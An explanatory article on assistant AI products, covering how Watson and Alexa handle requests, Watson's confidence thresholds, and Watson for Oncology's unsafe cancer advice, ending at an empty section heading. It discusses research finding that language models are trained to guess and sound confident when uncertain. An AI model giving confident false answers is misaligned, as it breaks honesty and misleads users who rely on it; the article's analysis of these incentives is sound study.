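# Assistant AI products such as Watson and Alexa: what they do safely, where their risks lie, and how far their role should extend

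## What are Watson and Alexa, and how does an assistant turn a request into an answer or an action?

Watson and Alexa are artificial intelligence (AI) products that help people with particular tasks on request. IBM built Watson to answer questions in ordinary English from a large store of text. Amazon's Alexa is a voice assistant, software that answers spoken requests or acts on them, for example by playing a song or switching off a lamp. Alexa's ability to act matters for safety because a misunderstood request can immediately change something in the house or place an order, whereas a wrong answer from Watson did no harm until somebody relied on it.

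### From a quiz show to the kitchen

An IBM research team led by David Ferrucci developed Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which contestants race to press a buzzer and respond to a clue. When the team tested the software on 500 old clues in 2006, it got about 15% right, while the best human players get as many as 95%. In a match broadcast in February 2011, Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful champions, and won the $1 million first prize.

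For the match, IBM gave Watson 200 million pages of text, including all of Wikipedia, and ran it without an internet connection. The software broke each clue into keywords and phrases, searched the text for related passages, drew up candidate answers and scored the evidence for each with more than a hundred language analysis techniques. It pressed the buzzer only when its estimated chance of being right was high enough. It could not hear the other contestants, so when Jennings wrongly answered one clue with "the 1920s", Watson gave the same answer straight after him.

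IBM then put the name on software for businesses. The software was first used commercially in 2013, to help with decisions about lung cancer treatment, and IBM later sold a range of Watson services over the internet. It sold its Watson health division in 2022, and since 2023 it has used the name watsonx for a platform where companies build and run their own AI models. Watson is now a brand name for products that retain very little of the quiz machine.

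Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 with a loudspeaker called the Echo. Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana were already handling simple tasks. Alexa's novelty was that outside developers could add functions to it, according to *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief Werner Vogels. Most households still used it for simple things like timers, music, the weather and the lights. Amazon (2025) reports over 600 million Alexa devices.

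In 2025 and 2026 all three of the big voice assistants moved to language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce a reply word by word. ChatGPT runs on one. Amazon showed a version of Alexa built on a language model in September 2023, but former employees told Fortune (2024) that it was only a demonstration and that the product was still not ready nine months later. The finished version, Alexa+, went into early access in the United States in March 2025 and opened to everyone there on 4 February 2026, as TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) reported. It costs $19.99 a month, or nothing extra for Amazon Prime members. Britain got early access in March 2026, and by late July Alexa+ was fully open in Canada and in early access in eight countries, including Britain. Japan followed on 28 October, according to a Japanese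 news report, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). Devices too old for Alexa+ keep the original Alexa, so both designs are in use.

On 4 September 2026 Google began replacing Google Assistant, which dates from 2016, with Gemini, its language-model assistant, on phones, tablets, watches, headphones and cars that run Android Auto. The Decoder's *Google will shut down Google Assistant starting September 2026* explained that users cannot switch back. By the end of the month Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, could no longer find the option to return to the old assistant on any of three phones. Existing Google Home speakers and Google TV keep Google Assistant for now, according to CyberShack's *Google Gemini replaces Assistant whether you like it or not*.

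Apple came last, releasing Siri AI, a new version of Siri, on 14 September 2026 (Apple, 2026). It launched as a public beta (trial version) in English, with five more languages due in October. Users have to opt in and may have to wait for access, and at launch Apple did not offer it in China or on iPhones in the European Union, as Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI* noted. Apple used Google's Gemini models in training the models behind Siri AI.

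### "Turn off the kitchen light at ten"

The original Alexa is the clearest example of how an assistant handles a voice request, because each stage is a separate piece of software. Suppose somebody says, "Alexa, turn off the kitchen light at ten."

Part of the work happened earlier, when the owner installed the lamp. She switched on a skill, an add-on that gives Alexa another function and often comes from an outside developer. This one came from the bulb's maker, and she linked it to her account with that company. Alexa then collected a list of her devices. According to Amazon's instructions for developers, a bulb's entry includes details such as its make, model and serial number, as well as the operations it allows, which for a simple bulb are "on" and "off".

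The speaker does only the first stage, which is to compare the sound in the room with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, the word (usually "Alexa") that makes a device start sending sound for processing. According to Amazon (2023), the speaker keeps the sound in a short buffer in temporary memory that it constantly overwrites, and no sound leaves the house until the program finds a match or somebody presses the button. Amazon's servers then check the same sound with more computing power and cut the connection if they find no wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. This second check can catch a false alarm, such as somebody calling for Alex, but it cannot detect a wake word that the speaker missed, because the servers never received the sound.

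Amazon's servers then convert the recording into text, a step called speech recognition. In Amazon's own example of a mistake, Alexa takes a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston.

Another program then works out the intent, which is the software's interpretation of what the user wants done. Here the intent is to switch something off, and the request also specifies which lamp and when. This stage can fail even when the transcript is perfect, because "ten" could mean tonight or tomorrow morning, and two lamps may have "kitchen" in their names. For its first five years, Alexa could not handle this request. It could control lights and keep time, but users could not combine the two until the end of October 2019 (Malay Mail, 2019).

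Once Alexa has identified the intent, it writes a directive, a short structured message that names the device and the operation. Amazon has fixed in advance which sentences lead to which message. In Amazon's *Tutorial* on building a skill for a light bulb, the developer doesn't have to write the sentences "turn on the light" and "turn off the light". The directive goes to the skill, which calls the bulb maker's servers. Those servers switch the bulb, and the skill reports the bulb's new state to Alexa. Some program also has to hold the command until ten. In Google's version of the feature, Google holds it. Google's *Scheduling smart home Actions* says that developers don't need to change their code and that users can schedule a command up to seven days ahead.

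In the last stage, the assistant replies in a synthetic voice. If the owner asks at nine for a lamp to be turned off at ten, "OK" can only mean that Alexa has accepted the command. The software can't check whether the lamp went out until ten, when the owner may be in bed.

A command spoken two metres from a lamp may travel to Amazon's servers, then to the bulb maker's servers, and back to the house. Without an internet connection, some devices can still change the volume, cancel a timer or control a lamp through a local hub, but Android Authority reports that almost everything else needs the servers. Apple's new models instead run on the phone where they can and otherwise on Apple's own Private Cloud Compute servers, according to Android Central's *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini*.

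### How errors multiply

Before the lamp goes out, four stages have to succeed: the wake word, the transcript, the intent and the command to the device. Let each of them be right 97% of the time (the figure is only an illustration). If the errors are independent, so that a failure at one stage makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all four succeed is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

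or about 88.5%. Roughly one request in nine goes wrong, although each stage on its own fails only three times in a hundred. To bring the whole request back up to 97%, the engineers would have to get every stage to about 99.2%.

Errors at different stages are probably not independent. Noise from a running tap can interfere with both wake-word detection and transcription, and when failures overlap on the same requests, fewer requests fail in total. If each of four stages succeeds 97% of the time, the overall success rate must be between 88%, if no two failures overlap, and 97%, if they always do. Independent errors give a rate near the bottom of that range.

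Overall accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. With eight stages at 97% accuracy each, again assuming independent errors, it is about 78%. This matters for the newer assistants, which take on tasks with many steps.

The calculation also treats all failures as equally serious, though their consequences differ. If the assistant misses its wake word, the user has to repeat it, but if it picks the wrong intent, it can switch off the freezer.

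### What changes when a language model reads the request

In the old design, developers had to keep long lists of the exact phrases a user might say, and users had to remember a formula, "Alexa, ask" followed by the name of the skill and the task. Vogels's blog compares this with the typed command lines of the 1970s. Amazon loosened the formula over the years, but the software still matched what people said to a list, and a request failed if it matched nothing on the list.

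Alexa+ uses a language model instead of lists of sentences written beforehand. The developer now describes what a service can do through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another, and the model translates ordinary speech into those requests. For example, it turns "I need some rustic white picture frames, around 11 by 17" into a structured search of a shop's catalogue, which can lead to a purchase after some back and forth. When Amazon presented the product in February 2025, its head of devices said that Alexa+ could also handle "play the music everywhere but don't wake the baby" by leaving out the nursery speaker, as Engadget's *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant* (2025) reported.

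Alexa+ first routes each request to whichever model suits it, including Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Language models have no built-in way to call an API, so Amazon built a layer that makes the calls for them and can string several together. For example, Alexa+ can respond to one request by booking a table for lunch and then texting the details to a friend. Amazon groups the instructions and APIs for each kind of task into units it calls "experts".

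If a business has no suitable API, Amazon plans for Alexa+ to use the business's website as a person would. In Amazon's example, a user's oven is broken, and Alexa+ finds a repair firm through the online marketplace Thumbtack, logs in, arranges the visit and reports back, with "no need to supervise or intervene". An assistant that works this way is an agent, meaning it uses other software to carry out a task of several steps without an instruction for each step.

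The user could now say, "Nobody needs the kitchen light after ten," a sentence that was not on the old Alexa's list. A language model can probably interpret it, but it has to choose between tonight and every night. Amazon's *About Routines by Voice with Alexa+* describes how a spoken request can become a standing routine. If the model wrongly chooses every night, she gets a routine she never asked for, and the model may well confirm it in clear, pleasant language despite the misunderstanding.

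That fluency creates a new problem, because a false reply can sound exactly like a true one. Older assistants mostly failed in ways that people noticed, by doing nothing or playing the wrong song, whereas a language model almost always produces a reply. Amazon concedes that such models often answer the same question differently and sometimes hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, and says this is unacceptable for controlling devices in a home. It tries to fix this by grounding answers in outside sources, and has signed up more than 200 news outlets for the purpose. The Decoder raises the same worry about Google's move from Assistant to Gemini. The old Assistant was deterministic, so the same command led to the same action every time, and it is unclear whether Gemini can be as dependable for simple tasks such as switching on a light. Tests are needed to show how well Alexa+ works in practice,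 since Amazon's announcements cannot establish that.

### Narrow AI and bounded assistants

An assistant is bounded if somebody has fixed its permitted tasks, data and actions in advance. Its safety depends more directly on this than on whether it is narrow AI, a system built for a limited set of tasks rather than for whatever a person can do. People often call products like Watson and Alexa narrow AI, and find that reassuring.

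The distinction hardly mattered for the Watson of 2011, which could play only one quiz, from one store of text, and could act only by buzzing, speaking, and making the game's choices and bets. The first Alexa was similar, since its list of phrases defined both its abilities and its limits. But that list grew as outside developers added skills. If a request names no skill, Amazon may send it to several skills and enable the one it judges best, so the speaker's owner has not personally approved every function.

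Alexa+ uses a language model and will accept almost any request, so its design no longer sets the limits on what it does. Amazon and the owner have to set them by choosing which services the assistant may call, which accounts and emails it may read, and how much it may spend. This is easy for a bulb that accepts only "on" and "off", because the model can't make it do anything else, however badly it misreads the request. A website is harder to limit because it offers whatever the site's owner has put there, including the button that confirms a payment.

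Nobody can list everything Alexa+ might attempt, so it is not very informative to call it narrow just because it cannot do everything a person can. A company could also build a tightly bounded assistant from a very general language model by letting it only answer questions about one washing machine's manual. Siri AI is much less confined. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos, and it can use the phone's camera to split a restaurant bill and pay friends their share. What else it can do depends on which functions Apple chooses to connect.

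## How did Watson know when to stay silent?

Watson estimated the chance that its best answer was right, and pressed the buzzer only when this confidence was above a threshold. On *Jeopardy!* a wrong answer costs a player the value of the clue and gives the other two a chance at it, so guessing at everything is a poor way to play. IBM had to build a machine that could find right answers and also identify, in about three seconds, which of its answers were probably wrong.

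The confidence figure came from DeepQA, the design IBM developed for Watson. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) described DeepQA a few months before the match.

### From a clue to a confidence figure

DeepQA starts by analysing the question. It looks for the part of the clue that the answer would replace, such as "he" in "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and for any word that gives the type of answer, such as "film" or "country". It can also break a clue into parts. One clue asked for the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, so the software could find the four countries first and then compare them. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different words for the type of answer, and the 200 most common covered less than half the sample, so IBM could not write separate rules for each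 type. Watson could not look most answers up either, since that worked for fewer than 2% of clues.

Watson then searches its stored text and databases and produces several hundred candidate answers. The search is deliberately loose, because later stages can throw out a bad candidate but cannot add a missing one. For about 85% of questions, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. For most of the rest, Watson could not answer correctly, and the best outcome was a low confidence figure and no answer.

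A filter then runs quick tests, such as whether a candidate is the right type of thing, and passes roughly 100 candidates on to tests that need more computation. For each remaining candidate, Watson searches again with the candidate added to the words of the clue. Adding "Nixon" brings up the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

More than 50 scoring programs then assess the evidence (DeepQA uses more than 100 techniques in all). A program that counts shared words gives "Ford" and "Nixon" nearly the same score because both names appear in the sentence. Another compares the grammar of the clue with that of the sentence and scores Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other programs check places and dates. When a clue asked who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not Cervantes.

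Watson then merges candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines their scores. Otherwise, it would rank two names for the same answer as separate answers.

Finally, the software turns all the scores for a candidate into one number. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, explain how. Each score x is multiplied by a weight β, and the software adds up the results:

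E = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, a total of 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. Statisticians call this method logistic regression. IBM set the weights by running Watson on 25,000 old clues with known answers, so that types of evidence that had usually pointed to the right answer counted for more. The team also tried neural networks and other more elaborate methods, but logistic regression consistently worked best.

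Watson's confidence was therefore a prediction based on its past results, and its reliability depended on how closely new questions resembled old ones. Ferrucci recalls that Watson did worse on clues written after 2002, when the show made its clues and categories more playful.

All this took two hours per question on a single processor. IBM cut the time to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over about 2,500 processor cores.

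### Precision and percent answered

IBM judged Watson on both percent answered, the share of questions it attempted, and precision, the share of those it got right. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers the percent answered and, if the confidence estimates are reliable, raises precision.

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with a system that would get 40 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If its confidence estimates were perfect, it would rank those 40 questions above the rest. Answering only the top 50 questions would then give 40 right answers, a precision of 80%. A second system with the same knowledge but meaningless confidence estimates would stay at 40% however few questions it answered.

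| Player or system | Share of clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's target, in 3 seconds or less | about 70% | over 80% |
| Winners of past games, on average | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, 74 wins in a row in 2004 | 62% | 92% |
| PIQUANT, IBM's earlier system | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |

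The human figures understate what the players knew, because a contestant can answer only after beating two others to the buzzer, while IBM tested its systems without competition. PIQUANT is the system that did so badly on 500 old clues before the project began (other accounts put its score at 14% or 15%). It was wrong more often than right even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident.

The team also tried an ordinary text search, using the search engine's own scores as confidence estimates. Its precision hardly rose when it answered fewer questions. A system that looked for answers in a database had better confidence estimates but could answer very few questions. DeepQA needed the text search's coverage as well as the database system's confidence estimates.

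Watson could score higher by staying silent when its confidence was low. Suppose it answers 100 clues and gets 68 right, which is close to its record in 2010. If each right answer gains a point and each wrong one loses a point, it finishes with 68 − 32 = 36 points. If it answers only the 70 clues where its confidence is highest, at 85% precision, it gets about 60 right and 10 wrong and finishes with about 50 points. Staying silent on the other 30 loses it about 8 right answers but avoids about 22 of its 32 wrong ones.

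These tests, on more than 2,000 questions that Watson had not seen before, are better evidence of its abilities than the televised win. Ferrucci and colleagues themselves warned that two games would be too few to be statistically meaningful. Watson also had a very fast and consistent buzzer. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) reports that Watson won 47 of 73 practice games against ordinary contestants and 39 of 55 against former tournament champions.

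### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what an error costs compared with what a right answer gains. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, b the gain if it is right, and c the cost if it is wrong. If silence gains and costs nothing, then answering brings on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c

which is more than zero only when

p > c / (b + c)

On an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue, a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so b = c and the threshold is 50%. That is close to the default IBM used. If an error does twenty times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Errors can easily be that harmful in medicine, where IBM took Watson next.

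With these penalties, the 2010 Watson at its quiz setting would have scored worse than a machine that never answered. Its 60 right answers would have earned 60 points and its 10 errors would have lost 200, for a total of −140. Raising the threshold to 95% would reduce the errors, but Watson would then answer far fewer questions.

Both extremes of the formula came up in real games. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, with one $800 clue left before the final round. A right answer would have guaranteed the win, and a wrong one would have left Watson no worse off than staying silent. Since c was zero, the threshold was also zero, and Watson's best move was to buzz however low its confidence. In other games, Watson was so far ahead that staying silent guaranteed a win, while a wrong answer could remove that guarantee, so the software prevented it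 from buzzing at any level of confidence.

Silence often has a value of its own, which may be negative. If Watson kept quiet, an opponent would often take the clue. With s for the value of silence, the rule becomes

p > (c + s) / (b + c)

Tesauro and colleagues calculated the confidence threshold for answering a $1,000 clue early in a game, using a human contestant as the example. A right answer raises the player's chance of winning by about 3.25 percentage points. Silence lowers it by about 0.86 points, because a rival may score. A wrong answer loses both amounts, or 4.11 points. The threshold is (4.11 − 0.86) / (3.25 + 4.11), or about 44%, so answering is the better choice even when the answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Several former contestants had objected strongly that even 50% was too low.

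Outside a quiz, the harm done by staying silent depends on who else can help. Declining a hard question does little harm if the assistant can pass it to a doctor. If there is nobody else to ask, silence does harm too, and a less certain answer may be worth giving.

All of this assumes that the confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Watson's figures were slightly too high around 50%, which was one reason not to go below that threshold. Such an error does little damage on a quiz. If answers at 50% confidence are right only 45% of the time, each loses a tenth of a clue's value on average. But where a wrong answer loses twenty times what a right one gains, answers at 95% confidence that are right only 90% of the time lose, on average, 1.1 times what a right answer gains, which is eleven times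 the quiz loss for the same five-point error. A system for high-stakes work therefore needs better calibration than Watson needed on television, and its developers have to check it with questions from that field, because good calibration on quiz clues is little evidence of good calibration elsewhere.

### "What is Toronto?????"

Watson made its most famous mistake when the rules did not allow it to stay silent. In Final Jeopardy, the last round of a game, players bet after seeing only the category, then see the clue, and all of them must answer. In the first of the two televised games, the category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" The correct answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway.

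*Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) reports a talk in which Ferrucci gave Watson's confidence as 14% for Toronto, 11% for Chicago and 10% for Omaha. eWeek had earlier put the figure for Toronto at about 30%. Both Toronto figures were far below the usual threshold, so Watson would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* explains that the five question marks showed the audience that Watson's confidence was low.

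A Canadian city could rank first because DeepQA treated the category as one piece of evidence among many. A strict filter would have removed the Canadian Toronto, though not the several small Torontos in the United States. The team had tried filters. When Watson kept failing to name a month in the category "Months of the Year", Ferrucci had the team restrict its answers to the twelve months. Watson then missed a clue whose answer was Ramadan, the ninth month of the Muslim calendar. City categories were also unreliable. In PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011), Ferrucci listed old clues from "U.S. Cities" whose answers were shuffleboard and the Erie Canal. He also reported that Watson ranked Chicago first, with more confidence, once the clue itself began "This U.S. City".

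The mistake cost Watson only the $947 it had bet. CTV News gave its total afterwards as $35,734, so the bet was less than 3% of what it had. Watson was ahead with a whole game still to play, which favoured a small bet. The software had also estimated its chance of being right from the category title alone, before the clue appeared. Tesauro and colleagues list US cities among the subjects where that estimate was unusually low.

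Watson's low confidence score limited the damage from its wrong answer, even though it had to respond. Designers of assistants that must respond to everything can likewise limit how much depends on a doubtful answer. But the score showed only that the answer was doubtful, not what was wrong with it. Watson had not established that the clue was about an American city, and it took a person to spot the obvious error.

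### Can language models stay silent?

A language model has no equivalent of Watson's buzzer unless its developers add one. It can output "I don't know" like any other reply, and how often it does so depends on its training.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual training teaches models to guess. Three of the paper's four authors were at OpenAI. In a small example from May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

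Some of a model's errors begin when it first learns from a large body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name or work. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. They show that such errors arise even if everything in the training text is true. Their work builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which argued that a model that predicts text well should sometimes state falsehoods, even under ideal conditions.

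Some false answers are still avoidable under that argument. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no false statements, though it would be useless. Kalai and colleagues also distinguish errors that a better model can fix from those caused by missing information. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while the company's R1 model, which works through a problem before replying, counted it correctly by spelling the word out. But a model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen, so it has to look the date up or decline to answer.

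After this first stage, developers train models further and compare them on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues see the incentive to guess at this stage. Most such tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This makes c zero in the threshold formula, so the threshold is also zero, and a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

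Two hypothetical models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 3 of them right. If only correct answers count, the second model ranks higher, 73 to 70, even though it gave 27 wrong answers and the first gave none. Under *Jeopardy!* scoring, which subtracts points for wrong answers, the first would win 70 to 46.

Human ratings during training may have the same effect. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and a model that learns from their ratings can learn to sound confident without being accurate.

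Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This reverses the rule for Watson's buzzer by starting from the threshold and calculating the penalty. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2), 9 for 90%, and 19 for 95%.

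The argument holds for test scores, but it is less certain that scoring explains most of the false answers people get. Kalai and colleagues offer proofs and a survey of tests, but no experiment showing that models guess less after developers change the scoring. Rewarding a model for abstaining also works only if something in the model distinguishes answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* casts doubt on whether models can estimate this. Kalai and colleagues cite more encouraging research, in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were accurate, and disagreement between repeated answers helped detect false ones. The three birthdays are an example of such disagreement, and a program that asked the question three times and compared the replies could have withheld all of them.

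Letting a model search for information, which is part of Amazon's plan for Alexa+, reduces false answers. But the model still has an incentive to guess when its search finds nothing, because guessing scores better on most tests. Unlike Watson, a model can also reply with a question or leave out a detail it is unsure of. For example, "sometime in autumn" would have been a correct and fairly useful answer about Kalai's birthday.

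Testing whether a model abstains well would require much the same measurements IBM made for Watson. Testers would set several confidence thresholds, count how many questions the model answers at each, and check how many of those answers are right. As the threshold rises, a model with good judgement should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it. Three wrong birthdays from a 2025 model are not enough evidence to tell whether 2026 models do.

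Even if a model is well calibrated, someone has to choose how confident it must be before it answers. *Jeopardy!* put a dollar value on every clue, so IBM could calculate what an error would cost. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties matching real harm would be impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the question, the use and the user. An assistant like Alexa+ may get a request for a song and a question about a medicine within a minute, and a confidence threshold that suits the song request is dangerously low for the medicine question. Choosing a threshold is easier for an assistant with only a few tasks, because its developers can estimate the harm an error would do in each task and test the assistant on questions of that kind.

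## What went wrong when Watson advised on cancer treatment?

Watson for Oncology was IBM software that advised doctors on cancer treatment. A few specialists at one New York hospital trained it on small numbers of invented cases, and IBM sold it around the world before anyone had shown that patients did better when their doctors used it. IBM's own medical staff and customers found that some of its advice was unsafe. Most of the published evidence in its favour measured how often Watson and doctors chose the same treatment, which is a poor measure of whether the treatment was right.

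### What the software took in and gave out

Hospital staff entered a patient's details, and the software returned a ranked list of treatments for the doctor to consider. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked at a hospital in Bangkok. The breast cancer version could use up to 270 kinds of information, including the tumour's features, earlier treatments, other illnesses and the state of the patient's organs. Nurses typed in the data by hand, and a cancer specialist checked it.

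The software showed recommended treatments in green, possible alternatives in yellow and treatments it advised against in red. It also linked to journal articles and to the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which many American cancer doctors consult.

Watson's standard for a correct answer came from training cases prepared with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which had agreed in 2012 to train the software. *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), an investigation by the medical news site STAT, revealed that one or two doctors trained the software for each type of cancer. The cases were "synthetic", meaning the doctors had made up the patients. In July 2017 the number of cases ranged from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. Watson therefore learned what those doctors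 preferred to prescribe, and had no data on how real patients had fared. A doctor who saw a green recommendation next to links to journal articles could easily have assumed that it was based on the research.

Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the use of invented patients. It told STAT that the developers had started with historical records in 2014, but that old records may not reflect the newest standards of care and that they show only the treatment each patient received. An invented case can include several options. Outside experts agreed that the method could work if the invented patients resembled real ones. One of them, Jonathan Chen of Stanford, wanted evidence that they did.

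IBM gave a different account in public. In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, claimed that Watson had taken in all of the hospital's data on past patients and their results. A product page from February 2017 referred to thousands of historical cases.

### "Unsafe and incorrect"

STAT based its report on parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, a cancer doctor and IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, gave to colleagues in June and July 2017. According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Norden criticised the small number of training cases, which IBM had chosen without advice from statisticians, and how slowly the software took up new research. Some of the advice departed from national guidelines. A doctor at a hospital in Florida told IBM that his hospital had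 bought the product for marketing and in the hope that it would improve, but could not use it for most cases.

In the best-known example from the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal haemorrhage, and its label carries a prominent warning against giving it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

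He was probably not a real patient. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT it believed the case came from IBM's testing of the system. STAT found no mention in the slides of harm to any patient, and nobody has publicly reported such a case. But the slides were a product review that did not track what happened to patients, so they cannot rule out that the advice did harm.

The Bangkok study shows that a similar mistake could occur with a real patient's data. Watson recommended two chemotherapy drugs and bevacizumab for one patient with advanced lung cancer, but a panel of specialists rejected this because of the bleeding risk and the cost. The patient's own doctors had not seen Watson's advice and had given a different treatment. For another patient with advanced lung cancer, the panel approved the same three drugs and rejected the doctors' choice of radiation alone. The combination was a reasonable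 treatment for the disease, but one fact about the first patient made it dangerous. A separate check against drug-label warnings could catch many such errors.

IBM told STAT that it had improved the software in response to customers and new research, with 11 releases in the past year that included national guidelines for several cancers. HealthExec, a trade news site, reported IBM's complaint that STAT's picture was out of date. The slides were about a year old. Norden had proposed either using more cases, with statisticians setting the minimum number, or basing the advice on standard guidelines adapted to each country. STAT could not establish whether IBM had adopted these proposals. By then, 230 hospitals were using the product.

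### How often did doctors agree with Watson?

Researchers mostly tested Watson for Oncology by measuring concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched that of a panel of doctors. Concordance varied widely between countries and types of cancer.

| Country | Cancer | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 93% |
| China (Shanghai) | Colon and rectal | 250 | 91% |
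| Thailand | Nine types | 590 | about 80% |
| South Korea and China | Stomach | 107 | 58% |

The Indian and Thai rates come from a review of earlier work in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, and the Shanghai result comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*. The stomach cancer figure combines two of the nine studies pooled in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021). For patients whose stomach cancer had spread to distant organs, agreement was only 42%.

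These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match. Most of the studies counted a treatment as a match if Watson had marked it green or yellow. On that definition, Zhou and colleagues found 81.5% agreement among 1,807 patients. When they counted only green treatments, agreement fell to 52.7% among 2,463 patients. In the seven studies that gave a full breakdown, doctors chose a treatment Watson had marked red in nearly 10% of cases and one it had not listed in another 6%.

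In his slides, Norden described IBM's studies of this kind as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and warned that a rigorous trial could embarrass the company while it was selling the product.

### Why agreement proves little

A high rate of agreement doesn't show that Watson's advice is correct, because the doctors may be wrong too. If Watson and the doctors both choose an outdated treatment, the case still counts as a success. If they choose different treatments, both may be acceptable. In China the main reason for disagreement was cost, and in Thailand it was often that regional guidelines differed.

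A program can also easily agree with doctors more often without giving better advice. If it marked every known treatment yellow, it would match the doctors every time but wouldn't help them choose a treatment.

Even if it were measured honestly, 100% agreement with doctors would be a strange goal, because software that always agreed with them might save them time but could never correct their mistakes. A Dutch company that was helping IBM introduce the product told STAT that it was more interested in whether Watson would challenge doctors' thinking. To find out whether that helps patients, researchers have to track outcomes such as survival and side effects, but concordance studies compare only treatment choices.

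Suwanvecho and colleagues designed a better test. They took 313 pairs of treatments, each made up of Watson's recommendation and the treatment the Bangkok doctors had actually given. They hid which was which, and a panel of experienced specialists judged the pairs in which the treatments differed. Both treatments were acceptable in 219 pairs. In 47 pairs only Watson's was unacceptable, in 19 only the doctors' was, and in 28 both were.

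Watson's recommendation was unacceptable in 75 cases (24%), compared with 47 (15%) for the doctors. The gap was widest in lung cancer, where Watson's recommendation alone was unacceptable in 19 cases and the doctors' alone in 4.

By the same numbers, the effect of Watson's advice would have depended on the doctor reading it. Always following Watson would have raised the number of unacceptable treatments from 47 to 75, while always recognising the better of the two options would have cut it to 28. Watson could therefore have helped doctors who were good at spotting its mistakes, but those who most needed its advice would probably have been worse at spotting them.

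These figures are rough. The panel did not review the 166 pairs in which the two treatments were identical, so it did not count any errors that Watson and the doctors shared. "Acceptable" meant that a treatment followed the hospital's own practice, which had changed by the time the panel met in 2019. IBM paid for the study and employed several of its authors, which makes a result this unflattering to Watson more credible.

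Some evidence suggests that Watson could help. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study of difficult breast cancer cases in which a team of doctors changed 5% of its decisions after using Watson, and the share of its decisions that followed guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. This is more useful than a concordance rate because it measures what the doctors did with the advice, but it doesn't show whether patients lived longer.

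### MD Anderson and the end of Watson Health

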